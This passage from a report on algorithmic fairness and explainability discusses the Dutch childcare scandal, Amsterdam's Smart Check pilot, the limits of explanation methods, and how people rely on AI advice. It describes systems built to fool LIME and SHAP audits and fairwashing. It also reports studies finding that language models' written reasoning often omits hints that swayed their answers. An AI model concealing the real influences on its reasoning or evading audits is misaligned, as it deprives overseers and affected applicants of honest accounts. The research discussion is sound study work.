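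The EU's AI Act partly answers the complaint about sanctions, but it doesn't make anyone at the lender the applicant's representative.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Parents in the Netherlands can receive an advance towards childcare costs from the tax authority, which may later reclaim it. From 2013 the authority used a risk model to choose which applications to check. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the model's inputs had included whether an applicant was a Dutch national, and that this was unlawful and discriminatory. *Xenophobic Machines*, a 2021 report by Amnesty, describes how officials had to review high-scoring applications without knowing why the model had flagged them.

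Most of the damage came from how the authority and the courts then applied the law. Under the authority's all-or-nothing reading, a parent who couldn't prove that she had paid her full share of the childcare costs could have to repay the whole benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. The highest Dutch administrative court accepted this reading until October 2019. In *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), published in December 2020, a Dutch parliamentary committee blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the courts.

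The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation with several news organisations, reports that the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years. Most were migrants or the children of migrants. Families fell into debt and some into poverty, and the government resigned in 2021. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says an algorithm played "a leading role" in the scandal. This may overstate the algorithm's role, since officials also identified families by investigating whole childcare agencies.

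Some of the requirements discussed earlier would have helped. A comparison of wrongful selections by nationality could have exposed the discrimination, and a clear explanation might have told a parent which receipt was missing. But neither would have changed the repayment rule. With a perfectly balanced model, the authority would still have ruined parents, at the same rate for every origin. Preventing that would have required a law limiting repayment to the amount a parent wasn't entitled to, and courts that enforced the limit.

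### Amsterdam's attempt to do better

Amsterdam began designing a welfare model called Smart Check in 2019 and wanted to avoid such mistakes. Caseworkers there read each application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who find no wrongdoing in more than half of them. The city hoped a model would send fewer people to investigators and be right more often. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people facing debt collection.

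The city took nearly every precaution that advocates of responsible AI recommend. Smart Check was an additive model, the readable kind described earlier, with 15 features. These excluded sex, nationality and age, and the team tried to leave out stand-ins such as postcodes. The city consulted its data protection officer and the consultancy Deloitte. *Researchworthiness*, the model's public entry in the city's Algorithm Register, lists a data protection assessment, a human rights assessment, and plans for staff to check every flag and be trained not to trust the model too much.

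The city also consulted its Participation Council, a group of 15 that included welfare recipients and their advocates. Officials presented the plan in the autumn of 2021 and held two more meetings. The council persuaded them to use fewer variables and to exclude age, but could not persuade them to abandon the project. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It added that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so running an algorithm on all of them was disproportionate. The council then stopped cooperating. Paul de Koning, who later managed the pilot, thought the council would never have agreed because there was "too much emotion" in the group.

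Two months later, the city tested the model on recent applications, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* sets out the results by nationality:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged for investigation | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
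| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city had decided to equalize the measure in the second row, so that needless investigations would burden each group equally. The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants by that measure, but biased in the other direction by the measure in the last row. The city then reweighed the training data, using the method described earlier, and the gap between Western and non-Western nationals almost disappeared. But the gap in the last row grew, as did a gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city hadn't tried to correct.

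In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. (Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August, the register from April to July.) The bias came back in the opposite direction:

| | Groups more often wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch nationals; women |
| First model | Non-Dutch nationals (30% more often); non-Western nationals (almost twice as often); men (14%) |
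| Corrected model, before the pilot | Men; hardly any gap by nationality |
| Corrected model, in the pilot | Dutch nationals; women (22% more often) |

Smart Check also failed at its main task. It sent more people to investigators than before and was no better than caseworkers at picking those who deserved investigation. Lighthouse Reports offers a plausible reason for the extra investigations. More than half of the cases in the training data deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people, so the threshold was probably too low. The city could have raised the threshold, but the reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

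Chance may account for part of the difference. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of men and 12.2% of women, with 800 applicants of each sex, the difference would be 2.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about three. The evidence is also limited because the city ran the journalists' tests itself, since privacy law kept it from sharing individual records, and it couldn't fully reproduce its own earlier results.

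In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it hard to justify a pilot showing that the algorithm "contained enormous bias". De Koning's team had wanted about 12 more months. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

The city council abolished the Participation Council on 24 January 2024 because an evaluation had found that the arrangement wasn't working properly, according to the official notice (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). Until the city had a replacement, it would consult organisations that represent welfare recipients. Later in 2024 or afterwards, an outside committee was investigating an anonymous allegation of racism in the welfare department, according to a letter to councillors, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst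 Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*. The letter was written before the committee had reached a finding. The register entry for Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, marks the model as out of use. It still claims that the model judges applications better than staff do, and it doesn't mention the results of the pilot.

### Did the safeguards work?

On one reading they did, because the city defined fairness in advance, tested the model on real applications and dropped it when it failed, before it could affect many more people. The city also measured the bias of its own caseworkers, which organisations rarely do. Rotterdam, by contrast, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups too often.

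Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, draws the opposite lesson. He told the journalists that the city had used every tool available and still went ahead with something that was "fundamentally a bad idea". He had warned that reweighing by nationality could leave migrant women, or those in certain postcodes, worse off without anyone noticing. The Participation Council had asked the city to stop more than a year before the pilot. Elected councillors learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to start, and one of them, Elisabeth IJmker, wondered whether the money could have paid for staff to talk to people in person.

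The safeguards caught a bad model. But a more accurate model with smaller gaps would have passed, and the council's objection to screening everyone for the sake of 3% would have applied to it equally. None of the city's tests could have settled that objection, so neither the pilot's failure nor a success could prove whether the project was right in the first place.

### In defence of requirements on models

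When the city stopped the pilot, it went back to caseworkers, who by the city's own analysis wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called this "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on bias among its staff but had postponed it several times by June 2025. People who defend requirements on models can reasonably ask why a city should drop a biased model but keep the biased process it was meant to replace.

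Critics also got much of their evidence from measurement. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, said that welfare recipients had always known the existing process was discriminatory. They had no figures to prove it until the city compared its caseworkers with the model. Institutions also change slowly. A lender could reduce its gap in wrongful refusals this year, while a reform of wages or housing might take decades to reach the same applicants.

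Amnesty replies that technical safeguards hinder more effective measures, such as legal bans. That may happen where an organisation uses a good test result to silence its critics. In Amsterdam, though, the project ended because of a bad test result, after critics had failed to stop it with their arguments.

In October 2023, Amsterdam's executive told the city's audit office that giving up algorithms entirely was neither possible nor desirable, and mentioned cars that scan number plates to check whether drivers have paid for parking (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2023). But those cars check a fact about one vehicle, whereas Smart Check used other people's cases to infer whom to suspect, which is the practice the critics oppose.

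### Participation, purpose and the power to stop

Amnesty wants states to ban risk profiling in policing, welfare and migration, even if a person makes the final decision, because by then the system has already flagged the people who come under suspicion. The ban would also cover systems based on hand-written rules. Officials could still act on concrete signs, such as a bank statement that contradicts what someone wrote on a form.

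Under a ban, officials would still have to choose whom to check unless they checked everyone, as Amsterdam did until 2007 by visiting every applicant at home. Random checks would treat all groups alike, but if the council's figure of 3% is right, they would find fraud in about three of every 100 investigations. Current investigations find some kind of problem in a little under half of cases. Hilde Weerts, who studies fairness in machine learning, told the university magazine Cursor in April 2026 that preventing fraud might be better. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, she calls it "a difficult question" whether governments should stop using such algorithms altogether.

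Other critics' demands could apply to a lender as well. In a form that someone can check, they might look like this:

| Requirement | Check |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Before collecting data, the lender states what the model is for, how its predictions would achieve that, and why a simpler change would not |
| Participation | A paid panel that includes refused applicants reviews the plan, and the lender answers each objection in writing |
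| Power to stop | Someone outside the project team can halt it, and must do so if a pilot misses targets set in advance |
| Refusal | An applicant can ask for an assessment without the model, at no disadvantage |

The entry on purpose follows Amnesty's test for governments, which also requires proof that acting on the predictions brings the intended social benefit. Finding more fraud than random selection would isn't enough. A lender, for instance, would have to show both that its model predicts who will default and that using it leaves fewer borrowers in debt they can't repay.

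It is easier to require participation than to make it effective. *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021), a proposal to the Council of Europe, calls for project teams to involve affected people throughout and to assess the effects on human rights with them. Amsterdam did some of this, and the people it consulted could change the list of variables but not the decision to build the model.

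Giving such a panel a veto would raise other problems. Welfare recipients have an interest in fewer checks, and loan applicants in easier credit, while taxpayers and depositors bear some of the cost. A panel of 15 also can't speak for everyone. One compromise is to let the panel suspend a project until an elected body has voted on it. Under that rule, Amsterdam's councillors would have debated Smart Check in the spring of 2022, before its first test, instead of hearing about it a year later.

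## Whether explanations describe the model truly and reveal discrimination

Anyone who wants to contest or stop a model needs to know what it does, but outsiders often get only a post-hoc explanation. That explanation may misdescribe the model, and even an accurate one may hide unfair treatment. For example, a lender could truthfully tell a woman that her credit history is too short, while neither of them knows that this rule wrongly disqualifies far more women than men.

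### Explanations of a scrambled model

Some of the early evidence came from image recognition, where a saliency map highlights the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered most to a model's classification. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested such maps by replacing a model's weights, the numbers it had learned in training, with random ones. They started at the layer nearest the output, worked back toward the input, and redrew the map after each step. Randomizing the weights destroys the model's ability to recognize objects, so a map that describes the model should change.

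Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM produced nearly the same maps no matter how much of the model was randomized. Plain gradients, which measure how much a small change in each pixel would change the prediction, passed the test. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of the bird stayed visible through several rounds of randomization, but the map soon stopped showing correctly which pixels counted for the classification and which counted against it.

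In another test, Adebayo and colleagues trained models on images with shuffled labels until the models had memorized more than 95% of the labels. Such models can only guess on new images, yet some of their saliency maps still looked sensible. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a model. Someone who saw a bird neatly outlined in such a map might well have concluded that the model had relied on the bird.

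A lender could run the same check by scrambling a copy of its credit model. If the software still gives low income as the reason, its explanation doesn't describe the model. Passing the check proves much less than failing it, because even uninformative explanation maps can do well. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) argue that researchers overestimate this check, because it ranks methods differently from tests of whether an explanation identifies what the output depends on.

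### Hiding a biased rule from LIME and SHAP

LIME and SHAP explain a model's decisions by running it on altered versions of an applicant's file. Many of these resemble no real application, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years in the same job. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that a dishonest company can exploit this to hide discrimination. Its system applies a biased rule to files that look real and a harmless rule to those that look altered, much as Volkswagen's cars behaved differently during emissions tests.

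Slack and colleagues built one system that judged 1,000 German loan applicants only by sex, and another that judged 6,172 defendants from the COMPAS data only by race. They report that standard versions of LIME and SHAP did not flag sex or race as important in any test case.

The attack has to be deliberate, so it is weak evidence about honest lenders. But a regulator asks for explanations partly because some lenders may be dishonest. Making the lender commit to one model in advance would not help, because the disguise is part of the model. Counting the favourable outcomes in each group would expose the bias immediately, since the biased rule gave them all to one group.

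### How much one explanation can reveal

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* that even honest explanations from common methods give no information about how a model treats other cases if there is no limit on the model's complexity.

Their proof depends on a definition of "informative". Imagine every model the lender might plausibly use. Once the applicant knows her own result, only the models that would have given it remain. The explanation then removes those that would have produced a different explanation. Now take a random sample of other applicants and list every pattern of decisions that the remaining models could produce for them. The explanation is informative if it has some chance of shortening that list:

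P(F_explain on S ⊊ F_predict on S) > 0.

Here S is the sample, F_predict contains the models that match her result, and F_explain contains those that also match her explanation. The symbol ⊊ means the first list lacks at least one pattern in the second.

This is a weak requirement, because an explanation only has to rule out a single pattern. SHAP still fails it for decision trees of unlimited depth. Such a tree can put each sampled applicant in her own tiny region and approve or refuse her without changing the SHAP values in the first applicant's letter. An ordinary counterfactual also fails. Telling the first applicant that she would have got the loan with €27,000 establishes the decision for only that exact file, and a deep tree could still refuse someone with €27,100. Collecting letters from a thousand applicants doesn't solve the problem, because Günther and colleagues extend their result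 to any finite number of explanations.

Explanations become informative again when the model's complexity is limited. SHAP, for example, is informative for trees with at most K levels. Even then the guarantee may be weak, because the proof uses a sample of more than 2^K applicants, which is about a million for 20 levels. Restricting the type of model is not always enough, since explanations of additive models, which many researchers regard as interpretable, are also uninformative if each feature's step function can have unlimited steps.

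No real model is arbitrarily complex, and the theorem doesn't prove that any particular lender's explanations are misleading. But an applicant who receives only an explanation can't tell whether the model behind it is simple enough for her to draw conclusions from the explanation.

### The cost of finding the nearest change

A counterfactual does reveal something about a complex model if it is guaranteed to be the nearest one. If no smaller change would have reversed the decision, the applicant knows that the model refuses every file closer to hers. But this guarantee is expensive. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, collected the known results on how hard the nearest counterfactual is to compute:

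| Model | Finding the nearest counterfactual |
|---|---|
| Single decision tree | Feasible |
| Simple linear classifier (perceptron) | Feasible |
| Model whose output only rises, or only falls, with each feature | Feasible |
| Neural network of the common ReLU type | NP-hard |
| Many decision trees added together | NP-hard |

"Feasible" means that the computing time grows as a polynomial in the size of the problem. Nobody knows a feasible method for an NP-hard problem, and finding one would prove that P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

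Artelt and colleagues add that settling for an approximate answer doesn't remove the difficulty. They consider programs that look for the change δ that minimizes

(h(x + δ) − y)² + λ · θ(δ),

where h(x + δ) is the model's prediction after the change, y the desired prediction, θ(δ) the cost of the change, and λ the weight given to cost. Unless P = NP, no fast program can guarantee a value within a factor of 2^p(n) of the best one for neural networks or combined trees, where n is the size of the model and p any polynomial. It can't even promise to be at most a million times worse.

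These results describe the worst case, and the new ones assume yes-or-no features, whereas income and debt are amounts. Artelt and colleagues point out that quick search methods often find useful counterfactuals anyway. A computer can also try all of the roughly one million combinations of 20 yes-or-no features, though it can't do the same for 100. A lender that uses a quick search should therefore describe the result as a change that would have been enough, not as the smallest one.

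### How a true counterfactual can mislead

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a 32-year-old loan applicant who earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her account. The bank rejects her application and suggests increasing her balance to $14,000. She expects a raise to $55,000, which would let her save $5,000 a year, so she plans to reapply at 34.

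Suppose she does that, and the bank refuses her again because its model requires a $20,000 balance for anyone over 33. The first letter was correct, because a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and a balance of $14,000 would have got the loan. But her age and income have since changed.

She had relied on assumptions that the bank never confirmed. One is monotonicity, meaning that saving more than the stated sum would also be enough. Another is that the counterfactual is stable, meaning that it still holds after other changes in her file, such as her being two years older and earning more. She might also assume stability around the input, meaning that the same advice works for people similar to her.

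Let f(x) be the model's score, with high scores meaning approval, t the lowest score that gets a loan, and x′ her file with the suggested balance. The counterfactual is stable if there are lower limits l and upper limits u around x′ such that

f(x) ≥ t for every file x with l < x < u.

It is also monotonic in savings if, for every file in that range,

f(x + λe) ≥ t for every λ ≥ 0,

where e adds one dollar to the balance. In the example, the upper limit for age is about 33, and she would have needed to know that. Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual is informative, in the sense defined above, if it is stable or stable around the input. Without either property it is not.

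### Explanation cards

Their remedy is the explanation card, on which the lender adds these limits to the explanation in plain words. They worked out an example for a decision tree that had learned from a set of German credit records, with amounts in Deutschmarks:

| Part of the card | What the applicant learns |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual | The system refused her for lack of savings; she should open a savings account and save 100 DM |
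| Monotonicity and stability | This holds as long as she saves more than 100 DM and doesn't open a checking account; her housing and other credits make no difference |
| Warning | Other changes, such as a new job or more dependants, may lead to another refusal |
| Similar applicants | People under 26.5 with no checking account and less than 100 DM in savings get the same refusal and the same advice |

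With this card, the applicant can plan around the conditions. She can also see that the model has a strange rule, since few people would expect opening a checking account to hurt an application. The card doesn't justify the rule, but it gives her something specific to ask about. The age limit may also raise a question about age discrimination, though it doesn't show how the model treats older applicants.

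Günther and colleagues also designed a card for SHAP, using the example of a doctor who checks a prediction of heart disease. The patient's predicted risk falls as age increases, even though one plot shows SHAP values for age rising from younger to older patients. This happens because changing the patient's age can also change the SHAP values of other features. A doctor who relied on the plot might expect the risk to rise, so the card adds a band that shows how far predictions could move if age changed, based on the 50 most similar patients. A very wide band means the doctor should not read the plot as a forecast.

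A card doesn't improve a bad explanation. If the range of stability covers only a few days and a few dollars, the applicant learns that the advice is useless, but at least learns this before saving for two years. The limits are easy to read off a small tree but probably much harder to find for a large neural network. Günther and colleagues have not yet tested whether applicants understand the cards.

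The guarantee also lapses if the lender retrains the model or changes the threshold before she returns. The lender could promise to judge her by the old model for two years, but it would then have to accept some loans that its newer model rates as too risky. Because the lender writes the card, someone else would have to check the stated limits against the model.

### From a faithful explanation to a finding of discrimination

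An explanation that describes a model correctly may still not reveal discrimination, although researchers often assume that it does. *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 175 articles and found seven kinds of claim about how explanations serve fairness. The vaguest is that explanations help achieve fairness in general. Others are that they help people report unfairness, find its sources, reduce it or judge it. Deck and colleagues found that many of the claims were vague, lacked a moral basis or exceeded what the methods can do.

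A low importance score for a protected trait doesn't prove equal treatment, though people often assume it does. If the lender's model never receives an applicant's sex, the SHAP value for sex is zero, but the model can still rely on features that correlate with sex, and LIME and SHAP generally don't account for those correlations. A high score doesn't prove unfairness either. If a break in employment predicts default among men but not among women, a model that uses an applicant's sex can avoid penalizing women for such a break.

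Explanations that are more faithful to a model don't necessarily reveal more of its bias. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) compared explanation methods on models that identify hate speech and found no clear link between how faithful a method was to the model and how well it revealed racial bias. Some methods scored higher on faithfulness but did significantly worse at identifying bias. An organisation that wants to use explanations to detect bias therefore has to test that ability separately.

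Explanations can also be worse for some groups than for others. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) found significant gender differences in the quality of explanations for several language models. The advice in a counterfactual explanation may also be harder for one group to follow. For example, two groups of refused applicants could be the same size, but most people in one might need €1,000 more in savings to be accepted, while most in the other need €10,000 more. Deck and colleagues note that conventional fairness metrics do not capture this difference.

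When an explanation reveals a bias, someone still has to find its cause. Fahimi, State and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Explaining to Diagnosing*, argue that research on explanations has neglected whether a bias originates in the system or reflects inequality in society. The right remedy depends on the cause, as Fazelpour and Lipton also argue.

### Do people notice?

Goyal, Baumler and colleagues tested how people use explanations from a biased loan model in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023). Participants saw ten applications at a time, five from women and five from men, and predicted who would repay on time. The model predicted that two of the women and three of the men would repay on time. Some participants also saw how much each feature had contributed to the model's prediction.

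One version of the application form listed the applicant's sex. The other listed her university instead, and women's colleges served as a proxy for sex. Explanations helped people notice the model's bias when the form listed sex, but not when it listed the university. In both versions, explanations made people more likely to accept the model's biased predictions, even when they had noticed the unfairness.

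Participants in the university version recognized the unfairness more often when Goyal and colleagues disclosed both that the model favoured men and how strongly each university was linked to sex. They also predicted timely repayment for more of the disadvantaged applicants. But someone has to measure the bias before it can be disclosed. The experiment used partly artificial data and online workers, so experienced loan officers might respond differently.

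The form of an explanation and the reader's education also affect whether people notice and challenge discrimination. *Explaining Models* (2019) found that explanations of individual cases exposed differences in fairness better than general descriptions of a model. In *Some Critical and Ethical Perspectives on the Empirical Turn of AI Interpretability* (2021), explanations that revealed sexist decisions raised the rate of claims from 47% to 78% among people with higher education. Among those without it, the rate went from 32% to 36%, a difference that could easily be chance. If applicants' complaints are the main safeguard, discrimination against less educated people may go unchallenged.

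Showing people more material can increase their support for a biased model. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026), participants in the "Everything" condition followed the model in 83% of cases, compared with 70% in the other conditions.

### Making an unfair model look fair

A company can also choose an explanation that flatters its model, which researchers call fairwashing. It trains an imitation that usually agrees with the model but treats groups more equally, then presents the imitation as the explanation. The model from the earlier section on fairness metrics, with 1,000 applicants in each group, shows how little disagreement this takes:

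| | Approved in group A | Approved in group B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender's model | 50% | 80% | 0.63 |
| Imitation | 60% | 70% | 0.86 |

The imitation approves 100 people in group A whom the model refuses, and refuses 100 people in group B whom the model approves. It agrees with the model in 1,800 of 2,000 cases, and equally often in each group, yet it passes the four-fifths rule and the model fails it. A regulator who checks only the rate of agreement would miss this difference, but comparing the imitation's approval rates with the model's would reveal it.

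*Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* found that fairwashed explanations, which make an unfair model look fair, generalize to people whose cases were not used to build them and transfer to other models. It concludes that detecting them will be difficult in practice. A 2026 survey, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argues that post-hoc methods that can only query a model can't reliably certify its fairness.

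### When a language model states its own reasons

Language models can write out reasons before or after giving an answer, but in the hiring experiments by Karvonen and Marks described earlier, this written reasoning did not reveal the models' racial and gender bias. A lender that relied on such reasoning instead of a separate explanation method could therefore miss discrimination.

Anthropic measured such omissions more directly in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Its researchers added a hint to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favours one answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

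The evaluator METR replied in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that these hints were so simple that the models didn't need to reason about them in writing. When METR made the hints complex enough to require several steps, the models' written reasoning nearly always revealed that they had used the hints. Written reasoning may therefore be a good way to monitor models on difficult tasks, even if it omits simple influences.

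A model's written reasons can only partly reassure a refused applicant. They might show how the model worked out her yearly income from six irregular payslips, because that takes several steps. But an applicant's name can sway a model without any steps, so the written reasons are least dependable where she might suspect discrimination. Newer models have replaced the ones in both studies, so a lender would have to repeat the tests on its own model.

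Explanation methods can also test what changes a model's answers instead of asking the model for its reasons. In *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026) adapted counterfactuals to language models by replacing words or sentences in the prompt with underscores. Because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time, they compared how often a result occurred over repeated runs. A separate program classified each answer, in their case studies by political leaning, toxicity or sentiment.

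A lender could run an application 100 times with the sentence about the applicant's career break and 100 times without it. If refusals fell from 60 to 30 when the sentence was removed, it mattered, whatever reasons the model wrote. This method takes many runs, and the number grows quickly if the lender also wants to find phrases that matter only in combination.

Having a second AI model read the reasons is cheaper but riskier. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 models that judge other models' answers. When an answer came with a plausible explanation, the judges rejected correct answers about 11 percentage points less often on average, and rejected wrong answers less often by a similar amount. Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, were exceptions. All 14 became stricter when the explanation didn't match the answer. A lender's automatic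 check would therefore probably catch reasons copied from another applicant's file, but it might miss reasons that are plausible but false.

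## Whether explanations help users trust a system when they should

A plausible explanation tends to make people accept advice whether it is right or wrong, much as it did with those AI judges. This matters to a refused applicant because she depends on the loan officer to notice when the model has missed her new job. Even an explanation that describes the model faithfully makes him less likely to notice if it raises his confidence in every score.

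### Why "users shall trust the system" is a poor requirement

A lender could test this requirement with a staff survey and pass by hiding the model's mistakes. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, distinguish "trust enforcement", which instils trust by presenting selected data, from "trust empowerment", which gives people all the relevant information and lets them judge for themselves. The lender could meet the requirement with either approach, but would fail it if the model got worse and staff rightly became suspicious.

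In *Trust in Automation* (2004), Lee and See defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. If the lender's model predicts well for employees but badly for the self-employed, a loan officer with calibrated trust relies on it more for employees than for the self-employed.

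Jacovi and colleagues made the idea more precise in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2021). They say a user trusts a system if he expects it to fulfil a particular contract and accepts the risk that it won't. For the loan officer, the contract might be that one in ten applicants who score 0.1 will default. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can fulfil it, and trust is warranted only if it results from the system's trustworthiness. One way to test this is to make the system worse and see whether trust falls. If an officer would trust the model just as much afterwards, perhaps because the screen looks professional, his trust is unwarranted even if the original model is good.

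Two better requirements can therefore replace the poor one. The first applies to the system and states the contract in measurable terms, such as a limit on errors. The second applies to users and requires appropriate reliance, which means following the system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Reliance is a behavior and trust is an attitude, so a person can have one without the other. A loan officer, for example, may distrust a score but follow it anyway because overriding it means filling in a form. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites research in which people accepted advice despite reservations about the system.

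### Trust in a machine or in the people behind it

The philosopher Mark Ryan argues in *In AI We Trust* (2020) that nobody can trust an AI system, and that what people call trust in AI is only reliance. Trust in the full sense involves the possibility of betrayal, and only someone who has motives or can bear responsibility can betray us. A bridge that collapses, for example, doesn't betray the people on it.

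One reply is that the trust is real, but it is trust in the people and institutions behind the system. Atf and Lewis describe a study in Vienna in which residents helped create a tool that showed their carbon footprints. Detailed breakdowns of the calculation hardly affected their trust, which came largely from the belief that researchers, not a profit-seeking company, had built the tool. A loan officer who says he trusts the score may likewise mean that he trusts the colleagues who tested it.

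If so, explaining one score is a poor way to earn trust, and an honest report on the model's past errors may work better. The reply also gives the lender a reason to name who is responsible for the model. But trusting the makers doesn't help the officer tell which of today's scores is wrong, and good colleagues can build a model that fails on unusual files. Somebody still has to measure how officers rely on the scores, whichever side is right about the word "trust".

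### How to measure appropriate reliance

The simplest way to measure reliance is to count how often users accept wrong advice (overreliance) and reject right advice (underreliance). Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that about half used this method. However, it counts users as overrelying even if they had made the same mistake before seeing the advice, when the advice changed nothing.

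Schemmer and colleagues proposed a finer method in 2023, which the other main group of experiments uses. The user decides alone, sees the advice, and may then revise the decision. Only cases in which the user and the system disagree and one of them is right count:

relative AI reliance = cases in which the user switches to right advice / cases in which the user was wrong and the advice right

relative self-reliance = cases in which the user keeps a right decision / cases in which the user was right and the advice wrong

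Suppose a lender's test finds 30 cases where a loan officer was wrong and the system right, and 10 where the reverse was true. The lender then adds an explanation and repeats the test with similar files.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed, of 30 | 24 | 27 |
| Relative AI reliance | 80% | 90% |
| Wrong advice followed, of 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Relative self-reliance | 40% | 20% |
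| Right final decisions, of 40 | 28 | 29 |

The officer gets one more case right with the explanation, so a lender that measured only accuracy would keep it. But he now rejects half as many of the system's errors as before. If he had followed the system every time, he would have made even more right decisions, 30 in all, with a self-reliance of zero. As long as the system is right in most disagreements, anything that makes people more compliant will improve their accuracy.

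The lender may also lose money despite making one more right decision. Suppose the three correct recommendations that users newly follow are to approve applicants who repay, and the two wrong ones are to approve applicants who default. At the amounts per loan assumed earlier, the lender gains $900 and loses $1,400, a net loss of $500.

Always following the system may be reasonable for an officer who can't tell its good advice from its bad. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) distinguishes judging reliance by its outcome from judging it by its strategy, and by the second standard this officer may do nothing wrong. But he then adds nothing to the system, and a refused applicant gains nothing from having a person look at her file.

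### The experiments up to 2022

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people use a model better when they can see how it works. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. Some saw a formula with two features and its weights, and others saw eight features or no formula. For the apartments used to compare the groups, the model gave every group the same predictions.

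People who saw the short formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed it no more closely than people who saw an opaque model with eight features, although they would have done better on ordinary apartments by following it exactly. The formula added $350,000 per bathroom, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. People who saw the weights corrected this mistake less than those who didn't.

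The likely cause was too much information. When Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues added a note pointing out the unusual apartments, the difference essentially disappeared. In another experiment, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and those with a visible formula corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. These findings count against Rudin's case for interpretable models but don't refute it, since an auditor with a week to study a scorecard can find a bad weight that a busy loan officer may miss among the numbers.

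Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in the studies where explanations had improved decisions, the model was more accurate than its users. Users could therefore have improved just by following the model more often. For their experiment with 1,626 users, they chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally good. The tasks were judging whether reviews of beers and books were positive and answering logic questions from a law school admission test.

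On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. People who saw the model's answer and its stated confidence reached 89%, better than either alone. Adding an explanation gave 88%. Explanations tended to raise accuracy when the model was right and lower it when the model was wrong, so the effects nearly cancelled out. Even human-written explanations brought no significant gain. The comparison was demanding because users could already spot doubtful answers from the confidence figure, but it was realistic, since a lender can easily display such a figure.

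If people accept explanations without examining them, the system could make them think first. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) analysed the choices of 199 people who were asked to replace the ingredient richest in carbohydrates in pictured meals. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to click to see them, wait 30 seconds, or decide on their own first.

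When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its suggestion immediately followed it 64% of the time. When the design slowed people down or made them decide first, they followed it 48% of the time, but they found the right ingredient in only 27% of these cases, compared with 49% for people who had no AI. Over all cases, slowing people down or making them decide first made no difference. Everyone who had the AI also had explanations, so the experiment tested how to present explanations, not whether to give them.

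The experiment is also evidence against measuring trust by questionnaire. When the AI was wrong, people performed best with the designs they trusted and liked least. The benefit was clearest among people who said they enjoyed mental effort. A lender that chose the design its staff preferred might well pick the one that leads them to miss the most errors.

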